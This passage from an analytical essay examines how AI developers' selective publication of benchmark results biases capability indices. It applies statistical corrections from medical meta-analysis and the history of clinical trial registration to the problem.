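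Wainer and Thissen also found that students don't perform their best when they are allowed to choose, which suggests that they are not very good at choosing. Unlike students, AI developers can see their result on a test before deciding whether to report it, so their choices are likely to introduce more bias.

*Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) gives the formal conditions for applying item response theory, the basis of the Epoch index, to exams that let students choose which questions to answer. Except in extraordinary circumstances, standard estimates are valid only if students' choices provide no further information about their unseen answers or their abilities once we know the answers they gave. Bradlow and Thomas add that common models with one or a few abilities do not solve this problem. Adding a second ability to a capability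 index is therefore an improvement but not a full correction.

The choices can also be useful evidence. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) reports that the questions a student chooses may measure proficiency as reliably as traditional grading of the answers. Similarly, a developer that reports results on very hard mathematics problems probably has a strong model, whatever the scores are. *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2017) models students' answers and choices together, and derives conditions under which allowing choice makes scores more precise.

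### Modelling ability and willingness to publish together

The best-known models of this kind deal with questions that people skip. Holman and Glas, in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, use item response theory twice, once for the answers and once for whether the person answered. For benchmarks, the second part would be

probability of publishing = 1 / (1 + exp(−(willingness − reluctance)))

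Each model has a willingness parameter, which is high if its developer publishes many scores, and each benchmark has a reluctance parameter, which is high if few developers report it. The fit estimates these together with model abilities and benchmark difficulties, and allows ability and willingness to be correlated.

If stronger models tend to have more published scores, a model with few scores is probably weaker than average. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6 with willingness to publish. Before seeing any scores, we would expect a model whose willingness is one standard deviation below average to have an ability 6 points below average. If the ability estimated from its scores is then average, with a standard error of 3 points, the joint model will lower that estimate by about 0.7 points. The correction would be larger for a model with very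 few scores.

The approach performs well in simulations that match its assumptions. *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* (Glas and Pimentel, 2006) found that ignoring the reasons for missing answers increased estimation errors significantly, and that modeling those reasons largely corrected this. *Nonignorable data in IRT models* (Glas, Pimentel and Lamers) extended the model of missing answers to include background variables, which for benchmarks could be a test's price or release date.

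However, these models correct for a developer's general reluctance to publish, while the greatest threat to a capability index is that developers withhold results because they are bad. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes cases where a missing answer depends on the person's general tendency to skip questions from cases where it depends on the answer itself, and warns that users may overestimate how well such methods work. The Holman and Glas model assumes that, given an AI model's ability and its developer's willingness to publish, a bad result is as likely to be published as a good one.

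Suppose two developers have equally able models, and each runs the same ten benchmarks and publishes five results. One picks the five at random and the other picks its best five, which raises its estimated ability by 3.7 points if the typical deviation is 5. Because both published the same number of scores, the joint model assigns them about the same willingness to publish and corrects both estimates by almost the same amount, so the second developer keeps nearly all of its advantage.

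To remove that advantage, the model needs an additional term, so that the developer publishes when

willingness − reluctance + responsiveness × deviation + other private reasons

is above zero. Responsiveness measures how strongly the developer reacts to a good or bad result. This combines the Holman and Glas model with Heckman's, and it also needs an instrument or some of the missing scores.

Existing benchmark tables would need changes before anyone could fit such a model. They would have to distinguish cells that a developer could have filled from those it couldn't, because the benchmark was too new or the AI model doesn't process images. Otherwise, the fit would treat every empty cell as a decision not to publish. They would also have to record who published each score, since a result from Epoch AI's own runs isn't evidence that the developer was willing to publish it. Microsoft's data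 already include the source of each score and the AI model's release date, but not why a cell is empty.

Even a better table would contain little data on most developers and benchmarks. Nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data appeared in only one developer's announcements, which makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark is unpopular or suits that developer's models. Analysts could assume that willingness and responsiveness are the same for all of a developer's models, although the developer's policy may change over time.

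The extra runs described in the previous section would help more than any of these refinements. If outsiders filled a random sample of the empty cells, we could compare the deviations in those cells with the published ones and estimate responsiveness without an instrument. About 100 filled cells might be enough to estimate roughly the average responsiveness across developers, which we could use in the model for the thousands of cells that remain empty.

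## Sensitivity analyses and bounds

Until someone runs the missing tests, an index maker has to guess how selectively developers publish results. It can still calculate how selective developers would have to be to change a conclusion, and readers can judge whether that much selection is likely. Medical statisticians face the same problem in meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies of one treatment. Copas and Shi argue in *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000) that nobody can correct for selective publication without making untestable assumptions, and they propose a sensitivity analysis instead.

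### Shifting the missing scores

Suppose a model has five published results, whose implied abilities average 150, and its developer omitted five others. An index that ignores the gaps rates the model at 150. We can instead assume that the omitted results fall d points below what the published ones predict, fill the five cells accordingly and refit:

estimate = (5 × 150 + 5 × (150 − d)) / 10 = 150 − d/2

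A rival that published all ten of its results is at 149. The first model's one-point lead vanishes once d exceeds 2, which statisticians call the tipping point. When only the leading model has omitted results,

tipping point = lead / share of results omitted

If the rival also has gaps and the same d applies to both, we divide the lead by the difference between their omitted shares. A leader that omitted 50% and a rival that omitted 30% would tie at d = 5.

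We can use the earlier bell-curve model to judge whether a tipping point is plausible. In that model, r measures how closely publication follows the results, and s is the typical deviation in ability points.

| Share of results omitted | Tipping point for a one-point lead | Value of r that would produce it (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | None (r = 1 falls just short) |
| 25% | 4 points | 0.47 |
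| 50% | 2 points | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.25 points | 0.14 |

At an r of 0.5, the moderate value used earlier, the one-point lead would hold up if the developer had omitted a tenth of its results, but not if it had omitted half.

The effect on a trend line depends on how much d changes. If developers omitted half of their results throughout, d would have had to rise by 24 points to produce the 12-point growth in bias needed to explain the whole acceleration of 2024. On WeirdML, 24 points is the difference between an expected score of 50% and one of 13%. The bell-curve model with s = 5 allows a d of at most 8 points at that rate of omission, so under this model selective disclosure could explain the one-point lead but not the whole acceleration.

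Omitted results are hard to count. A strict rule would count only suitable, unsaturated benchmarks that the developer reported for its previous model and then dropped. A looser rule would also count benchmarks that several rivals reported. Neither rule is clearly right, so it makes sense to calculate the tipping point under both. The refit should also fill in each missing score many times, with random scatter around the shifted prediction, so that the uncertainty intervals aren't too narrow.

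### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is known for an approach that doesn't require a value of d. The result is the range of averages that are possible when each missing score can take any value. If a model has scores on six of ten benchmarks, averaging 80%, the published scores add up to 480 points. The average over all ten is 48% if the other four scores are all zero, and 88% if they are all 100%. Assuming that the omitted scores average no higher than the published ones lowers the top of the range to 80% but doesn't change the bottom, which is the end that matters to a reader who suspects the model is overrated.

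The full range is 40 points wide because 40% of the scores are missing, and adding more benchmarks won't narrow it unless that share falls. In the 2025 Epoch table, which has 19% of its scores filled in, the range for a typical model's average over all the benchmarks would be about 81 points wide, too wide to support any ranking.

A floor for the missing scores makes the range more useful. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 50% on each of the four omitted benchmarks, and we assume the new model scores at least as high on each. The average is then between 68% and 80%, which puts the model ahead of a rival that published all ten scores and averaged 65%. This assumption is reasonable for a direct successor, but less so for a smaller and cheaper version.

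Worst-case bounds work badly for ability estimates, because the logistic curve assigns no finite ability to a score of zero. Epoch AI clips scores at 0.1%, but a zero on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope still implies an ability 86 points below the benchmark's difficulty. In an equally weighted average of ten results, replacing one score of 50% with a zero on such a benchmark would lower the average by almost nine points. A usable bound on ability requires an assumption about how deviations are distributed.

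### The Copas selection model

Copas and Shi's model makes such an assumption. It descends from Heckman's two-equation method, and Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, set out its publication equation:

inclination to publish = a + b / standard error + private reasons

As before, a study appears in print if its inclination is above zero, and r = 0 means no publication bias. The value of b is usually positive, because large trials have small standard errors and tend to reach print whatever they find.

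Statisticians have found all these numbers difficult to estimate together, so the analyst varies a and b instead. Each pair of values fixes how likely a small trial and a large trial are to be published. The analyst re-estimates the treatment effect for each pair and sees how quickly it shrinks as publication becomes less likely. According to the article on the *copas* software package, evaluations suggest that the approach gives a useful summary in around 80% of meta-analyses.

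The model relies on differences in size between trials. If small trials report larger benefits than big ones, the difference is evidence of how strong the selection is. Benchmarks don't provide this evidence, since developers have little reason to choose them by how precisely they measure ability. A benchmark's popularity would be a better variable than its standard error, but we would then also have to assume a value for r × s.

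Suppose two of a model's five published results are on popular benchmarks, where developers publish 95% of results, and three are on obscure ones, where they publish 20%. With r × s = 2.5, the expected bias is 0.3 points on each popular benchmark and 3.5 on each obscure one. Subtracting the average bias of 2.2 points lowers the model's estimate from 150 to 147.8. If developers instead publish 50% of results on the obscure benchmarks, the corrected estimate is 148.7. Both corrected estimates are below the rival's 149.

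### The largest bias that selection can cause

Copas and Jackson (2004), in *A bound for publication bias based on the fraction of unpublished studies*, removed the need to specify a publication equation. They assumed only that more precise studies are at least as likely to appear as less precise ones, and that results follow a bell curve. The bias then can't exceed

largest bias = (sum of 1/σ) / (sum of 1/σ²) × φ(z) / Φ(z)

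Both sums run over the published results. Here σ is a result's standard deviation, including real differences between studies, and φ(z)/Φ(z) is the same ratio as in the earlier bias formula. If all the results are equally precise, the first part of the formula is σ, and the bound equals the bias calculated earlier for r = 1. Publishing everything above a cut-off and nothing below it raises the average as much as possible.

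For five published results with σ = 5, the bound depends on the number omitted as follows.

| Results omitted | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 7.0 points |

In the worst case, one omitted result can erase a one-point lead, and it takes nine to erase a five-point lead. Precise benchmarks reduce the largest possible bias. With five omissions, it would fall from 4.0 points to 1.8 if three of the five published results had a σ of 2 and the fit weighted results by precision.

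In medicine, the bound can change the conclusion of a review. *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias* includes a cancer review in which five of nine trials reported an outcome. The worst-case adjustment moved the pooled odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.96, where 1 means no effect. In an asthma review, where 17 of 18 trials reported the outcome, the odds ratio moved from 0.28 to 0.32. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi later extended the method to confidence intervals and p-values.

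The assumption about precision is less likely to hold for benchmarks than in medicine. A developer whose most flattering results come from benchmarks with shallow slopes will publish the least precise results most often, and the true bias could then exceed the bound. Hu and colleagues show that the assumption may also fail in medicine when publication depends on statistical significance, and they calculate bounds numerically for a wider class of publication rules.

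The formula also requires the spread of all the results, but an index maker sees only the published ones. If a developer published only the better half, an analyst who used the visible spread would calculate a bound of 2.4 points when the true bias was 4.0.

### Treating some gaps as suspicious

The methods so far treat all omitted results alike. In 2014, Copas and colleagues published a model for trials that appear in print but leave out one of their outcomes. Assessors first judge each gap. A gap is high risk if they think that the researchers measured the outcome and found no significant effect, and low risk if the reason probably had nothing to do with the result. Copas, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based sensitivity analysis for outcome reporting bias in the meta analysis*, simplified the method. It chooses the treatment effect θ that maximises

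−(θ − usual estimate)² / (2 × standard error²) + sum over high-risk gaps of log P(no significant result, given θ)

The first term favours values close to the usual estimate. The second favours values near zero, because a missing non-significant result is more likely if the treatment has little effect. The 2014 version also varied two parameters for how reliable the assessors' judgements were, while the simpler version assumes those judgements are correct.

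Copas and colleagues applied the method to 12 trials of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. Nearly half of the trials had no usable data on how many patients became seizure-free, and after adjustment the original analysis appeared to have overstated the drug's benefit on this outcome by more than 20%. The estimate for the main outcome, a halving of seizure frequency, barely changed because only one trial's missing data on that outcome posed a high risk of bias.

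For a benchmark, we can replace "no significant result" with "a result below the developer's cut-off". Suppose the developer would have published any result implying an ability above 146, the level of its previous model. With s = 5, each suspicious gap adds log Φ((146 − θ)/5) to the sum. If all five gaps are suspicious, the estimate falls from 150 to 146.0. If only one is suspicious and the others have innocent explanations, such as the model being unable to process images, the estimate falls to 148.8.

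The cut-off is much easier to defend in medicine, where 5% significance is a widely shared convention. A developer's cut-off has to be guessed, and the guess affects the estimate. With five suspicious gaps, lowering the cut-off from 149 to 143 lowers the estimate from 147.1 to 144.8. *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (Saracini and Held, 2024) makes the cut-off less abrupt by letting the chance of reporting decline gradually as the p-value rises. In one version, significant results are always reported, a result with p = 0.10 has a 50% chance of being reported, and one with p = 0.50 has a 10% chance. The method also includes every gap, so assessors don't need to classify them.

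The 2017 paper also covers side effects, where researchers may prefer to hide high numbers, so each high-risk gap raises the estimate. For 5 of 12 side effects of topiramate, the original analysis had understated the harm by 10% or more. An index maker could make the same upward adjustment for hacking benchmarks if it suspected developers were withholding alarmingly high scores.

### Giving more weight to unfavourable results

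Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, describe selection with a single number. They call a result affirmative if it is statistically significant and in the hoped-for direction, and assume that affirmative results are η times as likely to appear as others. Within each group, they assume that publication doesn't favour larger effects. The correction is to count each published non-affirmative result η times:

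corrected estimate = (sum of affirmative results + η × sum of other results) / (number affirmative + η × number of others)

This version gives studies equal weight, while the original also weights them by precision. Setting the corrected estimate equal to a value q and solving for η gives

η = number affirmative × (affirmative average − q) / [number of others × (q − average of others)]

Suppose a model has six published results. Four are above a threshold that the index maker set in advance and imply an average ability of 152. The other two are below it and imply an average of 146, so the overall average is 150. If the developer was η times as likely to publish a result above the threshold as one below it, each result below it should get η times the weight. The average then falls to 149, level with a rival, when η = 4 × (152 − 149) / (2 × (149 − 146)) = 2. The model therefore loses its lead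 if η is 2 or more.

As η grows, the corrected estimate approaches the average of the unfavourable results alone, which is 146 here, so a lead over a rival at 145 would remain at any value of η. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) presents this as a check anyone can run, since it is an ordinary meta-analysis of the non-affirmative studies.

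In an analysis of 75 studies of violent video games and aggressive behaviour, the correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.08 in the worst case, so this kind of selection couldn't explain away the association. A finding that a class of cancer drugs delayed disease progression was more fragile. An η of about 2 would make the estimated benefit statistically uncertain, and an η of about 8 would remove it.

To judge which values are realistic, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated η in 58 meta-analyses. The average was 1.17, and an estimated 95% of true values were below 3.5. These figures come mostly from medicine and psychology, so they aren't a guide to AI developers. Mathur and VanderWeele tentatively explain the low average by noting that meta-analyses often include results that the original papers reported without emphasis. An AI index that includes less prominent scores from system cards may likewise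 be less affected by selection than one that relies on launch announcements.

The method can't help if a developer publishes no unfavourable results, since there is nothing to give more weight. It also goes wrong if developers publish mildly unfavourable results and hide the very poor ones. If the hidden results in the example implied abilities around 135, the supposed worst case of 146 would be far too optimistic.

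### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An older approach, proposed by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979, calculates how many unpublished studies with an average effect of zero it would take for a pooled result to lose its statistical significance. A large number suggests that the result is robust. The number is too high if the hidden studies' average effect is below zero, as it might be if researchers hid them because of their results.

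Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply the idea to unpublished variants of a model. They take a model's lead over a fixed rival and divide it by its standard error to get z. With no hidden variants, a z above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. They then suppose that the developer tested k variants and submitted the best one. The hardest case to rule out is that every variant is exactly as good as the rival and the winner was merely lucky. In that case,

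P(lead above m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))ᵏ]

G is the luck that all the variants share in their comparison with the rival, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. The kth power is the chance that every variant stays below m. For each value of ρ, Yang and Chen find the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%. Plotting k against ρ shows how many hidden variants the lead can survive.

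Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated. If the scores always moved together, the developer would gain nothing from luck by choosing the highest. The next table shows the z that a lead needs for 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues counted for Meta before the release of Llama 4. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival.

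| Lowest correlation between any two variants | z required | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Testing 27 variants can be equivalent to making anywhere from 5 to 19 independent tries. The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because the average can hide an unusual variant. If all but one of the variants are near-copies, the average correlation is high, but the very different one still gives the developer a second chance at a lucky score.

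On Chatbot Arena, testing the 27 variants would be much more like making 27 independent tries. Different users judge each model, so even identical copies can get different ratings by chance. Yang and Chen found that the ratings of models from the same company were almost uncorrelated, although they caution that this partly reflects how the ratings are calculated.

The correlation is also easy to measure wrongly. For five variants of a small Qwen model, it was about 0.9 across all the questions in two benchmarks but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The average gave a lower figure because GSM8K, where the variants agreed much less often, produced 91% of the random variation in the average. GSM8K's score is much noisier because it has 1,319 questions, compared with MMLU's 14,042. The right figure also depends on what we treat as random. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's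 choice of subjects as random too, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They then audited the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using results on individual questions for 395 models. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median z was 0.17. Neighbouring models in a list of 395 are bound to have similar scores, and the leaderboard may still clearly separate models that are far apart. For most adjacent ranks, ordinary sampling error already makes the order uncertain, so hidden variants are a secondary problem.

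Of the three claims that passed, the first-place model's depended most on the assumptions. With a z of 2.61, it held with up to 13 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42, 17 at 0.56 and 165 at 0.86. After Yang and Chen allowed for errors in their other estimates, these limits fell to 7, 8 and 30. The third-place claim failed with as few as three variants. The second-place model passed a stricter correction that needs no assumption about correlation, but the main method did not apply at the lower correlations because the model was too similar to its rival.

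The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer that keeps training new variants in response to benchmark scores. It also doesn't account for omitted benchmarks. Like the correction for the winner's curse, it needs results for individual questions, but a rough version of the uncorrected test can be run on the Epoch index. Assuming independent errors, and with standard errors of about 1.8 points, the 1.4-point gap between first and fourth place in September 2026 has a z of only 0.55.

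### A template for rankings and trends

*ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for medical reviewers to rate the risk of bias from missing evidence in a meta-analysis. An AI capability index could publish a shorter version beside each ranking and trend. This version would need to state the rule for counting missing results. It could also ask developers how many variants they tested and whether they chose those variants before seeing any benchmark results, as Yang and Chen suggest for leaderboards.

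The table completes the form for the hypothetical one-point lead and the 2024 acceleration. The calculations use s = 5 and, for the trend, assume that developers omitted half their results.

| Entry | Ranking: model A (150) leads model B (149) | Trend: growth rose from 8 to 16 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty | A is ahead in about 64% of draws | The method reports a false acceleration in 38% of simulations without one |
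| Scores chosen by developers | All 5 for A, all 10 for B | Share before and after the break |
| Gaps that developers could have filled | 5 for A, none for B | Share before and after the break |
| Tipping point | Omitted results average 2 points below prediction | Average shortfall grows by 24 points in 18 months |
| Largest bias under the bell-curve model | 4.0 points, against a lead of 1 | 4.0 points, against the 12 needed |
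| Hidden variants | Not significant even with no hidden variants | Number tested per release, before and after the break |
| Conclusion | Too close to call | Selective publication can't explain the whole change |

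## What trial registration changed in medicine

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst has to guess how many results were never published. For two decades, medical journals and governments have tried to replace that guess with a public list by requiring researchers to register a trial before anyone knows its results. Trials have become harder to hide, but researchers still report different outcomes from the ones they registered, and many sponsors miss the deadlines for posting results.

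### Missing trials and missing outcomes

Publication bias occurs when whole trials stay unpublished because of their results. Outcome reporting bias, described earlier, affects published trials. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, distinguishes the decision to publish a trial from the decision about which analyses to include.

The bias from unpublished trials and the bias from unreported outcomes need different remedies. If a company runs four trials, measures five outcomes in each, and publishes three outcomes from each of two trials, readers see six of the 20 results. A list of all the trials would reveal the two unpublished ones, but it would reveal the four outcomes missing from the published trials only if it also included what each trial had planned to measure.

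Before public registries, ethics committees had some of the best lists of planned trials, because researchers had to send them a plan before starting. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared such plans with the resulting journal articles. It started with 274 randomised trials submitted to two Danish committees in 1994 and 1995. Researchers had never begun, never finished or never published 172 of these. The other 102 had a total of 3,736 outcomes.

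In the median trial, the articles gave too little data on half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes to include them in a meta-analysis. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant efficacy outcomes as for nonsignificant ones (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0), and 4.7 times as high for harm outcomes (1.8 to 12.0). An odds ratio of 2.4 could mean, for example, that researchers fully report 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. Only 50 trials contributed to the efficacy estimate and 18 to the harm estimate, because the calculation needs variation within a trial. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said there were none, although all 42 had some.

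A trial's primary outcome is the one its designers chose as the main test of the treatment. In 51 of the 82 trials that named one (62%), the plan and the articles differed on it. The changes favoured significant results in 16 of these trials and non-significant results in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the other 21. The 62% therefore shows how loosely researchers followed their plans, and the odds ratios are better evidence of bias.

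### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a fuller record of drug trials than the journals did. Companies must register with the FDA any trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, fix its methods in advance and later submit the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files to check the published literature on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

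The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, companies and researchers left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and reported only three as failed or doubtful. A doctor reading the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, but the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations.

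| Trials and source of the figures | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All 74 trials, FDA files | 0.31 |
| The 51 published trials, FDA files | 0.37 |
| The 51 published trials, journal articles | 0.41 |

The journals overstated the drugs' effect by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Missing trials account for 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation in effect size, and the way published trials were reported accounts for the other 0.04. A list of trials alone would not have corrected the inflation from reporting.

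The study couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them. Other evidence suggests that researchers often don't submit their results. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* cites two studies in which 97% to 99% of the unpublished trials had never been submitted to a journal.

### The rules

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would require registration for publication. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* notes that researchers must register trials before enrolling participants. The requirement took effect in 2005, and registrations rose 73% within five months that year.

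In 2007, Congress passed a law that required many trials to be registered and added a requirement to post results. Researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule settled most of these disagreements in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the requirement to post results also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017.

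The European Union already required drug trial results to be reported within 12 months when it adopted its current regulation in 2014. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) describes the regulation's deadline and fines.

| | Journal editors, 2005 | US law of 2007, with the 2017 rule | EU regulation of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | Design and planned outcomes | Design, planned outcomes and summary results | Trial plan and results |
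| When | Before the first participant enrols | Registration within 21 days of the first enrolment, results within a year of the last primary-outcome visit | Plan before the trial starts, results within a year of its end |
| Who must act | Researchers who want to publish in these journals | The sponsor, or a lead investigator it designates | The sponsor |
| Penalty | The journal refuses the paper | Fines of more than $10,000 a day | Fines, which differ by country |

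The US duties don't cover early safety trials of drugs (phase 1), behavioural studies or small feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the registry's 500,000 or more studies aren't subject to these duties. Sponsors can also get a delay for a product that the FDA hasn't yet approved.

These rules serve three purposes, which the older antidepressant trials illustrate. Disclosing how many trials existed would have shown doctors that 23 of the 74 had not been published. Fixing outcomes in advance would have exposed the 11 that were published as successes after failing or giving doubtful results. Requiring results to be reported would have let anyone calculate the effect size of 0.31. The journal editors' rule serves only the first two purposes, while the American and European laws are meant to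 serve all three.

### Antidepressants after registration

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). The 30 trials of these drugs included 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged half of the trials positive.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
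|---|---|---|
| Trials without a positive result that were reported openly | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 (32%) | 0.05 (21%) |

The absolute inflation halved, but it fell by only about a third as a share of the true effect, because the newer drugs were also less effective. Both figures are uncertain. The inflation for the newer drugs disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

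The paper's list of 30 trials gives a more direct clue about registration. All 22 trials with a registry number were published, compared with two of the eight without one. However, two failed trials among the 22 appeared only in a pooled analysis that emphasised a positive result. Companies openly reported six of the eight failed trials that had a number and one of the seven that did not.

We would expect this if registration made trials harder to hide, but it is weak evidence that registration was the cause. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so decisions about a single product could explain most of the difference. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and large trials are harder to ignore. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about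 much of the improvement anyway.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a larger change across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

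Missing trials can't easily explain the fall, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. A better candidate is the freedom to choose an outcome afterwards. The median trial in the Danish study had 20 efficacy outcomes. If a treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows a significant benefit is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

Outcomes in a real trial are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but a researcher who can pick the best outcome still has many opportunities. Twelve of the 25 later heart trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main finding, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

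The dates in the paper's tables make registration look less decisive. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so nobody could have registered them there at the outset. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Late registration might still have stopped researchers from changing the outcome once they saw the data, but it can't have shaped the original plans. The series also has a gap, since none of the earlier trials was published after 1996.

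Several other things changed over the period:

- **The choice of outcome.** Sixteen of the earlier trials used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with about four of the later ones. This doesn't explain the fall, however. Among trials that measured events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.
- **The comparison treatment.** About the same share of trials used a placebo before and after 2000 (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons aren't the explanation.
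- **Ordinary care.** Patients in the comparison groups probably received better treatment in later years, which would leave a new drug less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin can't rule this out.
- **The funder's role.** The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Its staff could have held researchers to their plans without any public registry.

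Null results can also become more common long after registration is routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. The share of trials without a significant primary result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, and the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The earliest period includes only five trials, so this is at most a hint that other changes, such as trial size, can affect how common null results are.

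Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, and their data can't separate the effect of a public registry from that of a stricter funder. Fixing outcomes in advance probably contributed, since researchers in 12 trials had other positive findings that they could otherwise have presented as the main result.

### Outcomes still change after registration

If registration reliably held researchers to their planned outcomes, published reports would match the registry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested this on all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

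The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, about five per trial. In 58 trials (87%), the reporting broke the guideline, though some lapses were minor, such as one missing secondary outcome. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to include. That policy is defensible, but it is inconsistent with endorsing a guideline that requires all planned outcomes to be reported.

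It's unclear whether outcome switching has become rarer. COMPare summarises an earlier review in which the median study found primary-outcome discrepancies in 31% of trials, half the Danish figure, but the studies covered different journals and used different definitions. Not all discrepancies favour the treatment, either. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a study of 152 surgical trials, in which 75 had discrepancies and 21 of those favoured significant results.

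Registration did make outcome switching visible. Chan and colleagues needed confidential files to detect it, while the COMPare team could use public registry entries and protocols, spending one to seven hours per trial. But visibility restrains researchers only if someone compares the planned outcomes with the reported ones and an editor acts on the discrepancies.

### Deadlines without fines

Deadlines for reporting results have worked even less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, on time or late, for 63.8%. The on-time share had stopped improving in mid-2018.

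Companies were more likely than universities to meet the deadline, with about three times the odds after adjustment for other differences. US government trials met it least often, at 31.4%. Once a trial was overdue, however, a company's results were more likely to stay missing. Perhaps universities more often miss deadlines through neglect and companies by choice, but DeVito and colleagues didn't examine motives. They also didn't compare posted results with missing ones, so their figures measure how much is missing but not how much bias that causes.

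By one estimate, the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then. No record was found of the agency imposing any fines or taking any other enforcement action under the rule. The FDA said it aimed for voluntary compliance.

Figures published in 2025 and 2026 show the same weakness, although they describe trials that ended years earlier.

| Trials | Share with results in a registry |
|---|---|
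| Seven California universities, trials ending 2014–2017 | 46% |
| French public-sector trials ending in 2021 | 21% within three years |
| French private-sector trials ending in 2021 | 69% within three years |

The Californian figure comes from *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025), which includes trials whose results the law did not require to be posted. Researchers had published journal articles on 69% of these trials, so many results missing from the registry were available elsewhere. The French figures come from Prescrire, which notes that sponsors rarely meet the European requirement despite the threat of fines.

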